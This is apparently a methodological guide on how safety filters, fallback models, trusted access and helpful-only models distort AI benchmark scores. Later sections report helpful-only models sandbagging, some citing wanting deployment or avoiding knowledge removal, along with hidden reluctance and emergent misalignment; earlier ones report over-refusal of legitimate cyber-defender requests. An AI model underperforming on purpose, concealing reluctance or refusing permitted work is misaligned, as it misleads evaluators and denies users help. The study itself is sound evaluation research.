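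Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt, and those refusals probably also came from the filter. In Anthropic's launch tests, which set Fable 5 to block requests without falling back, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. The Cybench refusals don't show whether the model would have refused by itself.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention policy, not because of refusals. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days on models of this class to help it detect misuse. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to keep no data, because its private questions stop being useful if they leak. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. A missing score therefore does not necessarily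 mean that the model refused the test.

### Why the same model's score changes over time

A developer can change a filter without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes such a change. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. Staff then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

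In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks because Anthropic considers them dual-use, meaning they could serve both helpful and harmful purposes.

Suppose a filter blocks 40% of the questions in a biology test, and the model gets 90% of the others right. If blocked questions count as wrong, the model scores 54%. If the filter then blocks 85% fewer questions, or 6% of the test, and the model still gets 90% of the others right, the score rises to 84.6%, although the model has not changed.

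The 85% figure describes the mix of requests in Anthropic's products, so it can't be applied to a real benchmark in this way. The refusal rate may have fallen by more than that on a test of everyday medical knowledge and hardly moved on a virology test. Only rerunning a test would show how much its refusal rate changed.

The fallback model for biology changed too. Blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and now go to the newer Opus 5. Blocked cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's apps still go to Opus 4.8. Blended biology scores from June and late August can therefore differ both in how many answers came from the fallback and in how good those answers were.

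Even the test date may not be enough to identify the filter. According to Anthropic's help page, the new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on August 6 and would come to Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry later. During the rollout, two evaluators who tested Fable 5 on the same day through different cloud services could have been subject to different filters.

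Changes can also lower a score. In June, Fable 5 scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Anthropic then suspended access to the model for a while, and when it returned, Mercor measured 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in one of the test's two categories. Scores for using records from running software to find faults fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while scores for building and connecting systems fell from 61.33% to 59.33%.

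Mercor attributes the drop to added safeguards, and the results fit that explanation. A model that had become worse at programming in general would probably have lost points in both categories, and this model's results on Mercor's other agent test were mostly unchanged. But the comparison was between two dates, so other changes to Anthropic's service between them may have contributed.

The test may also change. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, published when Opus 5 came out, lists the score as 60, and Artificial Analysis's page of September 1 lists it as 62. The index had gone from ten tests to nine by the time the score was 60. No one can attribute any of these changes to the filter without rerunning the same tests.

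### How filters affect scores of later models

Filters remained a problem with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns customers that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of previous Claude models. Artificial Analysis reports that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens on its index. That figure isn't comparable to the 8% for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks. If fallbacks tend to happen on questions with short answers, 4% of tokens could come from far more than 4% of tasks.

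Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the models' work. The company used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and reported how many tasks they took part in. The table's last column is calculated from those counts, and the GPQA row uses the range worked out above for Fable 5.

| Test | Model | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Fallbacks counted as failures | Only tasks without fallback |
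|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 38–44% | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74.4% | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The scores on SRE Bench, a test of keeping online services running, are the hardest to interpret. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did without help, or 41.8%. A fallback model took part in the other 195, and only 32 of those succeeded. If Fable 5.1 had worked alone throughout, it could have passed between 28 and 223 of the 262 tasks, or 11% to 85%. The published 22.9% is mainly a result for the Opus models, so it is not a valid basis for judging whether Fable 5.1 is good at this work.

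Some fallbacks also occurred on legal tests. Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Legal Research Bench from 55.29% to 54.33%. The effect is small, but an evaluator who looked for blocks only on biology and cybersecurity tests would have missed it.

The filters on Claude's Opus models are narrower. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that most requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 trigger no intervention, while a narrow set of riskier requests either fall back to another model or get no answer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds that Opus 5 answers questions in biology, chemistry and the life sciences itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas. A biology score for Opus 5 should therefore reflect much less of another model's work than a biology score for Fable 5.

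Fallback can also distort comparisons between models in the same family. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, but the API offers no automatic fallback for Claude Haiku 5.5. An evaluator who runs both with the same settings may get answers from Sonnet 5 when Sonnet 5.5 refuses, but only refusals when Haiku 5.5 does. If refusals count as zero, part of the gap between their scores will come from the fallback.

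Published rankings don't always show which kind of score they use. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, Fable 5.1's listed name includes the words "Default Fallback", so readers know that other models supplied some of the answers. Snorkel AI's summary of Agents' Last Exam lists 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra, with no note on refusals or fallbacks beside either figure.

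A search found no comparison of scores with and without blocked items for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the effect of their filters on published results is unknown. The effect could be large for an OpenAI model on some subjects, because OpenAI's filter often blocked GPT-5.5 in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

### What to record

An evaluator can't reconstruct most of this afterwards from a table of right and wrong answers. The log should contain the following for every item:

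- The stop reason and any policy area, for every call to a model. This includes calls by subagents, which can fall back separately while the main agent stays on the original model, and calls to a model that grades the answers, since a filter can block the grader too.
- The model that produced each answer, taken from the usage data and not from the name in the request.
- The point at which a block came, and what the model had read or done just before it.
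- The fallback setting, the models it allowed, and whether the service streamed the answers.
- The number of retries after a refusal. One of Inspect's standard agents tries again three times by default and another doesn't try again at all, so the same model could show different refusal rates.
- The date and time, and the company or cloud service through which the evaluator reached the model.
- The version of the filter, if the developer gives one, and the version of the test.

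Software can lose some of this information. According to UK AISI's documentation, when a fallback model answers, the API does not report which policy area caused the original block, but Anthropic's documentation shows the policy area in the handoff marker. The API may have changed, so before starting a long test, an evaluator should send a few requests that are likely to trigger a fallback and check what gets logged.

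The filter's version will often be missing, and the responses that Anthropic documents have no field for it. An evaluator can partly make up for this by keeping a small fixed set of requests, some that the filter blocked in an earlier run and some that it let through. Running the set at the start and end of a test, and again before any later comparison, would reveal a large change in the filter but could miss a change confined to one subject.

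With these records, the evaluator can publish the score with fallback answers, the score with blocked items counted as failures, and the score on the items that the tested model handled alone, along with the number of items used for each. If the filter blocked many items, none of these scores will show how the model would have responded to them. To find out, the evaluator needs the developer to provide access with the filters removed or loosened.

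## Stating authorization and purpose to reduce refusals

Before asking a developer for looser safeguards, an evaluator can truthfully tell the model that the task is, for instance, a sanctioned test, a competition exercise or a security check approved by the system's owner. This is the mildest way to reduce refusals because it leaves the model and its filters unchanged, so the result still applies to the released product.

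The model can't verify a user's stated authorization or purpose, and an attacker can type the same words. Under trusted access, by contrast, the developer checks who the user is and then loosens the safeguards on that user's account. A score obtained with this access applies to a different system from the one the public uses.

### Authorization statements in a cyber defense competition

The main evidence on authorization statements suggests that they can increase refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Of the models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

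| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Without / with an attack term such as "exploit" | 11.2% / 30.5% |
| Without / with an authorization signal such as "blue team" | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| With an attack term, without / with an authorization signal | 28.7% / 50.0% |

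Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, so some of these groups are rough. Their authorization signals include the word "defender", which would also match a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program. They report the task refusal rates without counts, so the 43.8% rate could come from 7 refusals in 16 requests or 70 in 160.

They suggest that an authorization statement may confirm to the model that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. But students may have mentioned authorization mainly when their requests sounded like attacks. Models would then refuse those requests more often even if the statement had no effect.

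To separate these explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the authorization signals but keep the technical purpose. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Judging from the published rates, only about 130 requests contained an authorization signal, so this is a drop of roughly ten refusals, from 28 to 18.

### Could chance explain the fall?

Campbell and colleagues describe "rephrasing refused prompts", which suggests that they rewrote only the 28 or so refused requests and kept the original results for the rest. If so, the refusal rate could not have risen, because no answered request was tried again. Some of the refused requests would also have been answered on a second try with the same wording.

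Chance alone could explain the fall in the refusal rate only if 37% of the refused requests got an answer when repeated unchanged. For example, if about 35% of the requests had a 63% chance of refusal on each try and the others had none, the first run would give a refusal rate of about 22%, and repeating only the refused requests would lower it to about 14%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests to Llama 2 unchanged and found that refusals can be at least this inconsistent.

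If the researchers instead reran all 130 or so requests, chance could have moved the rate in either direction. Chance alone would then produce an eight-point difference less than one time in ten, which makes the result suggestive but weak evidence. Campbell and colleagues don't report rerunning unchanged prompts, so the study doesn't establish that removing the authorization language caused the fall.

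Errors in detecting refusals further weaken the result. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it matched any phrase on a list, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. Three of them also labelled 200 replies by hand. The phrase list flagged 50% of these as refusals, while the majority of the human labellers judged 35% to be refusals, and the two methods agreed on 80% of replies. These figures imply that the list wrongly flagged 35 of its 100 supposed refusals and missed 5 refusals among the other 100 replies.

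Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. However, the list flagged half of this sample but only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the sample's overcount may not apply to the whole. If 35% of flagged replies and 5% of the others were mislabelled across the full dataset, the true refusal rate would be about 12.3%, almost the same as the published one. Even then, if rewording the requests removed all the false alarms among the flagged replies, the 21.8% would fall to about 14% without any change in the models' willingness.

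The rewriting may also have changed more than the authorization signal. In the published example, a student asks for a tool to try default passwords on a network's web applications, for a cybersecurity competition try-out. The model refused this request and answered the rewritten one. The rewritten request still mentions a "cybersecurity challenge", so the model could have inferred a legitimate purpose from it too.

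Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when students described an attack already under way, but he gives no figures. He also presents the 12.2% as outright refusals and weakened answers as additional, but the source paper's 12.2% includes both.

A search found no controlled comparison in which a true statement of authorization or a competition framing lowered refusals on a capability test. The closest evidence is from *RefusalBench*, which tested alternative system prompts. These prompts changed refusal rates far more for other developers' models than for Anthropic's. Wording can clearly change refusal rates a lot, but its effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

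### How framing can change the answers

Truthfully telling a model that a task is a test may make it more compliant than in ordinary use, which is helpful for measuring capability but misleading for measuring the product's safety. The model may also try less hard, like the one in *Lessons from a Chimp* that underperformed to protect its chance of deployment.

Framing can also raise scores without affecting willingness. An agent that knows it is in a hacking competition can infer that the system has a flaw and that someone has already found it, so it has reason to keep looking. An agent examining an ordinary system might reasonably give up earlier.

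An evaluator can reduce these effects by stating the authorization without mentioning a test or its consequences. For example, the evaluator could write, "You have permission to work on this system, which is isolated from the internet." This statement is true of many agentic tests and reveals little about how anyone will use the result. The model may still guess that it is being tested.

### A design that separates willingness from accuracy

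An evaluator can measure the effect of an authorization statement with a small factorial experiment, which tests each type of statement (authorization or neutral) with each type of item (hazardous or harmless). The two statements should be about the same length, so that length doesn't explain any difference in results. The harmless items should require the same skills as the hazardous ones.

Suppose there are 100 items of each kind, and that with the authorization statement the model answers all the items it answers with the neutral statement, plus some more. The last column counts only the items it answers with both statements.

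| Items | Statement | Refused | Right, of items answered under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Neutral | 40 | 36 of 60 |
| Hazardous | Authorization | 15 | 36 of 60 |
| Harmless | Neutral | 4 | 77 of 96 |
| Harmless | Authorization | 3 | 77 of 96 |

The authorization statement reduces refusals by 25 points on the hazardous items and by 1 point on the harmless ones, so 24 points of the reduction are specific to the hazard. Accuracy on the items answered under both statements does not change, so there is no sign that the statement affected effort or gave away useful information.

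If the model also gets 10 of the 25 newly answered hazardous items right, its score rises from 36% to 46%. Under the neutral statement, the model's capability could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on how many of the 40 refused items it could have answered correctly. The authorization statement narrows that range to between 46% and 61%, so the evaluator learns more about the model's capability.

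Other results would call for a different reading:

- If accuracy falls on both kinds of item, the statement has probably reduced the model's effort in general, and the evaluator should not use it to estimate capability.
- If accuracy rises only on the hazardous items, the model may have been leaving out risky details under the neutral statement.
- If accuracy falls only on the hazardous items, the model may be agreeing to the task and then weakening its answers or sandbagging.

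The evaluator should run every item several times in every condition, in random order and in a fresh conversation each time. Retrying only the refused items would repeat the problem in the competition study, unless the evaluator also retries them with the original wording and compares the results. Detecting small effects requires many items. An evaluator needs about 350 prompts in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 21.8% to 13.7% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces this number.

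A third version that explicitly describes the task as a capability test would show whether awareness of testing has an effect beyond that of authorization.

### What verified users can and cannot do

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified defenders looser safeguards. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

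| Access | Open to | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, after a review with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
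| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding vulnerabilities, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing with specially trained models |

Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent at every access tier. An evaluator who writes test items in the voice of a criminal should therefore expect refusals even with the highest access. Anthropic also warns that the model and its classifiers may block some permitted work.

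Not every evaluator will qualify. Individual researchers can get only Defense Access, which does not list exploit development among its uses, and Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption, which could deter evaluators with secret test questions, as Anthropic's retention policy deterred ARC Prize. For tests run through the API, an administrator must also switch on access for a particular workspace after approval, and tests run from any other workspace will still be subject to the standard safeguards.

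*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how access levels affect responses to cybersecurity requests. When an ordinary user asks for a demonstration of a published software flaw, either a filter flags the request or GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 builds the demonstration but declines to try the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, agrees to try it. The examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the policy but don't measure refusal rates.

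The Next Web reports some of OpenAI's own measurements of the share of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, that each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, Blue removes the system-level cyber filters, but Sol itself can still refuse. Sol's own refusals therefore seem to account for nearly all the failures on these requests.

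Verification appeared to matter much more in Kassianik and colleagues' uncontrolled before-and-after comparison on Cybench, although their access level may have differed from Blue. Still, the contrast suggests that looser filters can reveal a great deal of capability on competition challenges but almost none on requests that the model itself declines.

The specialist models completed far more of the advanced requests, 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and also trained it to be more capable, so its score may overstate what Sol could do if it did not refuse. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a closer stand-in for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in capability.

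Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows a cleaner comparison. It reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, and that gaps between their scores reflect tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents doing scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score by at most about a point. Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards probably lower Fable's scores much more.

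Both companies also have programs for biologists. Anthropic gives verified life scientists more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program lets selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, though it still blocks some requests.

An evaluator who uses trusted access should record the program, the tier and the exact model, because the model name may be an alias. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes "gpt-daybreak-blue-latest" as an alias that currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists a similar alias for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If OpenAI points either alias to a newer model, two runs under the same name could differ in both capability and refusal behavior.

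## Testing a version that its developer has freed of safeguards

Trusted access loosens a product's safeguards but leaves some in place. A developer can go further for its own tests, or for outside evaluators it works with closely, by switching off the deployment filters or supplying a helpful-only model.

### Switching off filters or training away refusals

Turning off the filters leaves the model with the same weights that the public uses, so it is as capable as the released model, but it also keeps its trained refusals. A helpful-only model should refuse very little if the developer removes the filters too. However, it has different weights, and the training that stopped it from refusing may also have changed its capabilities.

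Switching off the filters is therefore the better choice when the model itself rarely refuses the test. This seems to be true of Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all the results on cyber capability come from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and earns up to 16 points per attempt for progress. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points and ran its own code on more than half of the flaws. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so a test of the public product would mostly have measured the filters.

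A model without filters might still underperform because it stops early. ExploitBench checked for this with a second set of attempts, in which the software prompted Mythos 5 to continue whenever it stopped before succeeding or running out of turns. Its average rose only to 10.75, so stopping early had lowered its results only slightly.

Turning off the filters would not be enough to test other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, seems to have declined nearly all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests even with them off, so an evaluator would need a version that doesn't refuse.

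### How developers make a helpful-only model

A developer could test a copy of the model saved before its safety training began, but there may be no suitable copy. Developers can mix refusals into the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and some researchers have added them to the text a model first learns from. A copy saved before any of this would be a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it would do badly on a long agentic task even if it didn't refuse.

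Some base models also tend to refuse. *Mis generalization of helpful only fine tuning* describes training several open-source base models on harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests, even though the conversations contained no refusals. A likely reason is that developers now train base models on text that includes many conversations in which chatbots refuse.

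A developer may therefore have to train the refusals away, which is how Anthropic describes making its helpful-only models. The simplest recipe, which the researchers call anti-refusal training, starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that comply with harmful requests. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for complying. The researchers mixed mathematics problems into both steps to preserve the model's general abilities. Developers have not said publicly how they made most helpful-only models, so outsiders can't tell how closely they followed this recipe.

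### Which version each test used

Anthropic's system cards show which version the company used for many of its tests.

| Test | Model | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Mythos 5 | Helpful-only, from an earlier stage of training |
| Expert red teaming and uplift trials in biology and chemistry | Mythos 5 | Helpful-only, from an earlier stage of training |
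| Automated tests on designing new biological sequences | Mythos 5 | Final model |
| Tabletop exercise on plant disease | Mythos 5 | Final model |
| AI research and development | Mythos 5 | Standard model |
| Cybersecurity | Mythos 5 | Final model, filters off |
| Influence campaigns | Opus 5 | Helpful-only and fully trained |
| Influence campaigns | Mythos 5.1 | Helpful-only |

An uplift trial measures how much a model's help improves what people can do. In these trials, Anthropic generally used a helpful-only version where the standard model would have refused, and the standard model otherwise. It also gives some outside testers a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

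The influence-campaign test shows why testing two versions is useful. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run a campaign, but Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well short of running one on its own. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 in this test.

Another way to avoid refusals is to choose harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. The tabletop exercise did this by giving six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. According to Anthropic, this was the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons. Because the task was defensive, the company could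 use the final model without worrying about refusals. However, six teams are too few to show that the specialists' advantage had disappeared, and skill at protecting crops may not carry over fully to weapons.

The choice of version matters more when a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when it concludes that the model has one. OpenAI (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Refusals during testing could not have made Astra look more capable than it was, so they cast no doubt on this finding. The tests could have overstated its capability only for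 other reasons, for example if the tested version had extra cybersecurity training that the released one lacks.

By contrast, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. In this case, a refusal, or a low-effort answer from a helpful-only version, could have affected the result.

### Signs of reluctance in helpful-only Mythos 5

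Anthropic looked for this problem in 2,440 transcripts from its tests. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version taking the automated tests about known biological weapons, 500 from cyber tasks and 240 from AI research tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, including any sign that the model had considered them. A researcher then read every transcript that scored above a low cut-off.

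There were nine such transcripts. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing, then decided to make a real effort. In two others, it wrote in its reasoning that it did not intend to try very hard at one part of a harmful task. The ninth was harmless because the model had only declined to use a trick that would have inflated its score. The eight that showed reluctance are about 0.5% of the helpful-only version's 1,700 transcripts.

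Both cases of reduced effort came from a test in which models design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks DNA suppliers run. Mythos 5 produced workable designs for only 2 of 10 pathogens, but reluctance is unlikely to have lowered its score. Reluctance to help with evasion should have lowered scores on the evasion criteria, yet every model got full marks on them. The models differed only on how well the fragments would assemble. Reluctance could still matter in a test with stricter checks, because in some transcripts the model wrote that its designs would not pass modern screening.

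Helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, lower than Mythos Preview (0.81) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.82). Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that omit small steps the scoring guide credits, and does not consider it a real loss of ability. But omitting steps is also a typical form of partial compliance. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if the same version omitted as many steps on a harmless laboratory task. The lower score did not affect the safeguards, because Anthropic was already treating Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

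Anthropic thinks reluctance is unlikely to have changed its conclusions. It found no case in which these doubts led to a refusal or to materially worse work. The helpful-only version also tended to point out weaknesses in its own answers, so expert testers would probably have noticed when it held back and pressed it for more. Several of the most important tests also used harmless tasks.

These are good reasons, but the review could find only reluctance that showed in the transcripts. If a model left something out without mentioning it in its reasoning, the grader might have given the transcript a low score, and no researcher would then have read it. The same system card reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested does not always appear in what it writes, so its reluctance may not always appear there either.

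Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, although it expects their dangerous capabilities to be similar. It could easily have done so with the tests on designing biological sequences, which require relevant skills and which the final model did not tend to refuse. Any large difference in scores would therefore have come from something other than refusals.

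### Faults in existing helpful-only models

*Mis generalization of helpful only fine tuning*, by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs, gives more reason to check. It examines helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx, a helpful-only model based on Qwen3-32B; and a refusal-ablated version of Qwen3.5. All of these models are older than Mythos 5, and it is unknown how much each fault applies to newer models.

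Two of the faults can directly lower a score on a dangerous-capability test. One is that the model may still refuse some requests. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5, and to a lesser extent Opus 4.5, sometimes refused the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and several other tests. An evaluator who assumed that a helpful-only model never refuses would have counted these refusals as failures.

The other is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The researchers gave each model simple arithmetic problems, a goal in the system prompt, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the standard version. The standard version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the setup, while the helpful-only version reasoned that the goal mattered more than getting the answers right. The other helpful-only models sandbagged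 about as much as their standard versions or less, so removing refusals does not generally increase sandbagging.

Training a model to do whatever it is told could plausibly produce this result. The experiment's system prompt gave the model a goal, and underperforming helped achieve it. Most capability tests give the model no such goal, so the result does not show that helpful-only Opus 4.5 would hold back on an ordinary test. The result is another reason to keep the consequences of a high score out of the prompt.

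Most of the helpful-only models also supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that a model trained never to refuse may also learn not to question anything. This could affect tests in which people work with the model, because a model that accepts a bad plan is less useful than one that points out the mistake.

In the tests of Mythos 5, the outside experts similarly found that the model often noticed scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway, without advising them to reconsider. Anthropic cites this habit as one of its main reasons for judging the model to be below the threshold for new weapons. But the experts were generally using the helpful-only version. If anti-refusal training caused part of the habit, the final model might have better judgment than those tests showed. Without a comparison of the two versions, it is unclear how much of the habit came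 from that training.

The remaining faults matter less for a capability score but show how shallow the training can be:

- Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given.
- Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts.
- Jinx, the refusal-ablated Qwen and helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed some emergent misalignment, which means that narrow training had made them behave badly in unrelated situations. Jinx was by far the worst and sometimes suggested that users commit crimes. Sonnet 4's lapses were much rarer and mostly took the form of wishing for fewer restrictions.
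- The models based on Qwen often gave answers that favored the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive subjects.

Mythos 5 seems to have avoided the worst of these. Anthropic used a helpful-only model based on Claude Opus 4.8 to run and score about 1,450 simulated investigations of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, and the same number of the standard version. Both versions very rarely took misaligned actions on their own initiative. One of the largest changes was that the helpful-only version acted less consistently with its stated views. It would say that helping with misuse was wrong and then help anyway, which is a much smaller problem for a capability test than refusing.

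### Can better training fix these faults?

To see where the faults come from, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Some versions received only anti-refusal training. Others also trained on conversations about a constitution, a written description of how a helpful-only model should behave. A third group received both kinds of training and also learned from synthetic documents based on the constitution, which were intended to make the character part of what the model had learned about itself.

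| Behavior | Anti-refusal training alone | With questions about the constitution | With questions and synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Shows emergent misalignment | Sometimes, and more as training went on | Less | Less |
| Expresses regret after complying | Very often | Less | Very rarely |
| Ignores a system prompt that tells it to refuse | Often | Less | Less |
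| Supports a user's delusions | Often | Often | Often |
| Sandbags on arithmetic | Less than with documents | Less than with documents | Significantly more than the standard models |

Further training of any kind might have caused some of these faults, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on the same amount of harmless data. Those models still complied with few harmful requests and did not become severely misaligned, which suggests that the anti-refusal data caused the faults. The amount of misalignment also depended on which model had written the example answers in that data, even when the requests were the same.

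The most thorough training, which included synthetic documents, produced the models with the most consistent character, but these models also sandbagged the most. They occasionally sandbagged even without an assigned goal, and wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to be deployed or to avoid having knowledge removed. A model that was slightly more misaligned but sandbagged less would give a more reliable score. Of the three recipes, the one that adds only questions about the constitution looks like the best compromise for measuring capability.

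A drawback is that Haiku trained this way often cited its constitution in its reasoning or wrote that there was no reason to refuse. A search for safety-related language would flag many of these transcripts, although the model was complying in full.

A helpful-only model may also react badly to more training. In a study of emergent misalignment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an older reasoning model, for giving wrong information or writing insecure code. The resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to get its best performance on a task. Although they do not normally reward wrong answers, they should repeat their checks after fine-tuning.

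### Checking a helpful-only model before relying on it

An evaluator should first confirm that the helpful-only model is as capable as the released one by giving both models the same harmless questions. These questions should require the same skills as the test of dangerous capabilities. A general knowledge test would be easier to arrange but could miss a loss of ability in, say, planning laboratory work.

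Suppose the released model gets 400 of 500 questions right and the helpful-only model gets 390. Only the released model is right on 35 questions, and only the helpful-only model is right on 25. The difference is 2 percentage points, but with this many disagreements the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 point in the helpful-only model's favor to 5 points against it. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 3 points could not yet call the two versions equally able. Four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval.

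The two versions should also come from the same stage of training. Anthropic took its helpful-only Mythos 5 from an earlier stage than the final model, so a difference between them could come from removing refusals or from training that the earlier version never had.

If the helpful-only model is weaker than the released model, the evaluator can reduce the resulting error by using it only for the items that the released model refuses with its filters off. Suppose the helpful-only model scores 5 points lower on every kind of question, and the released model refuses 30% of the dangerous test. Using the helpful-only model for the whole test would understate capability by 5 points, while using it only for the refused items would understate capability by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points.

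The evaluator should then count the remaining refusals by topic, because a few refusals on one kind of weapon can leave that part of the score very uncertain. Even if the model refuses none of 300 independently chosen items, its true refusal rate on items of that kind could still be about 1%. The count should include partial compliance. The evaluator should separately count the transcripts in which the model considered refusing, to identify answers that need a close reading, though those answers may be perfectly good.

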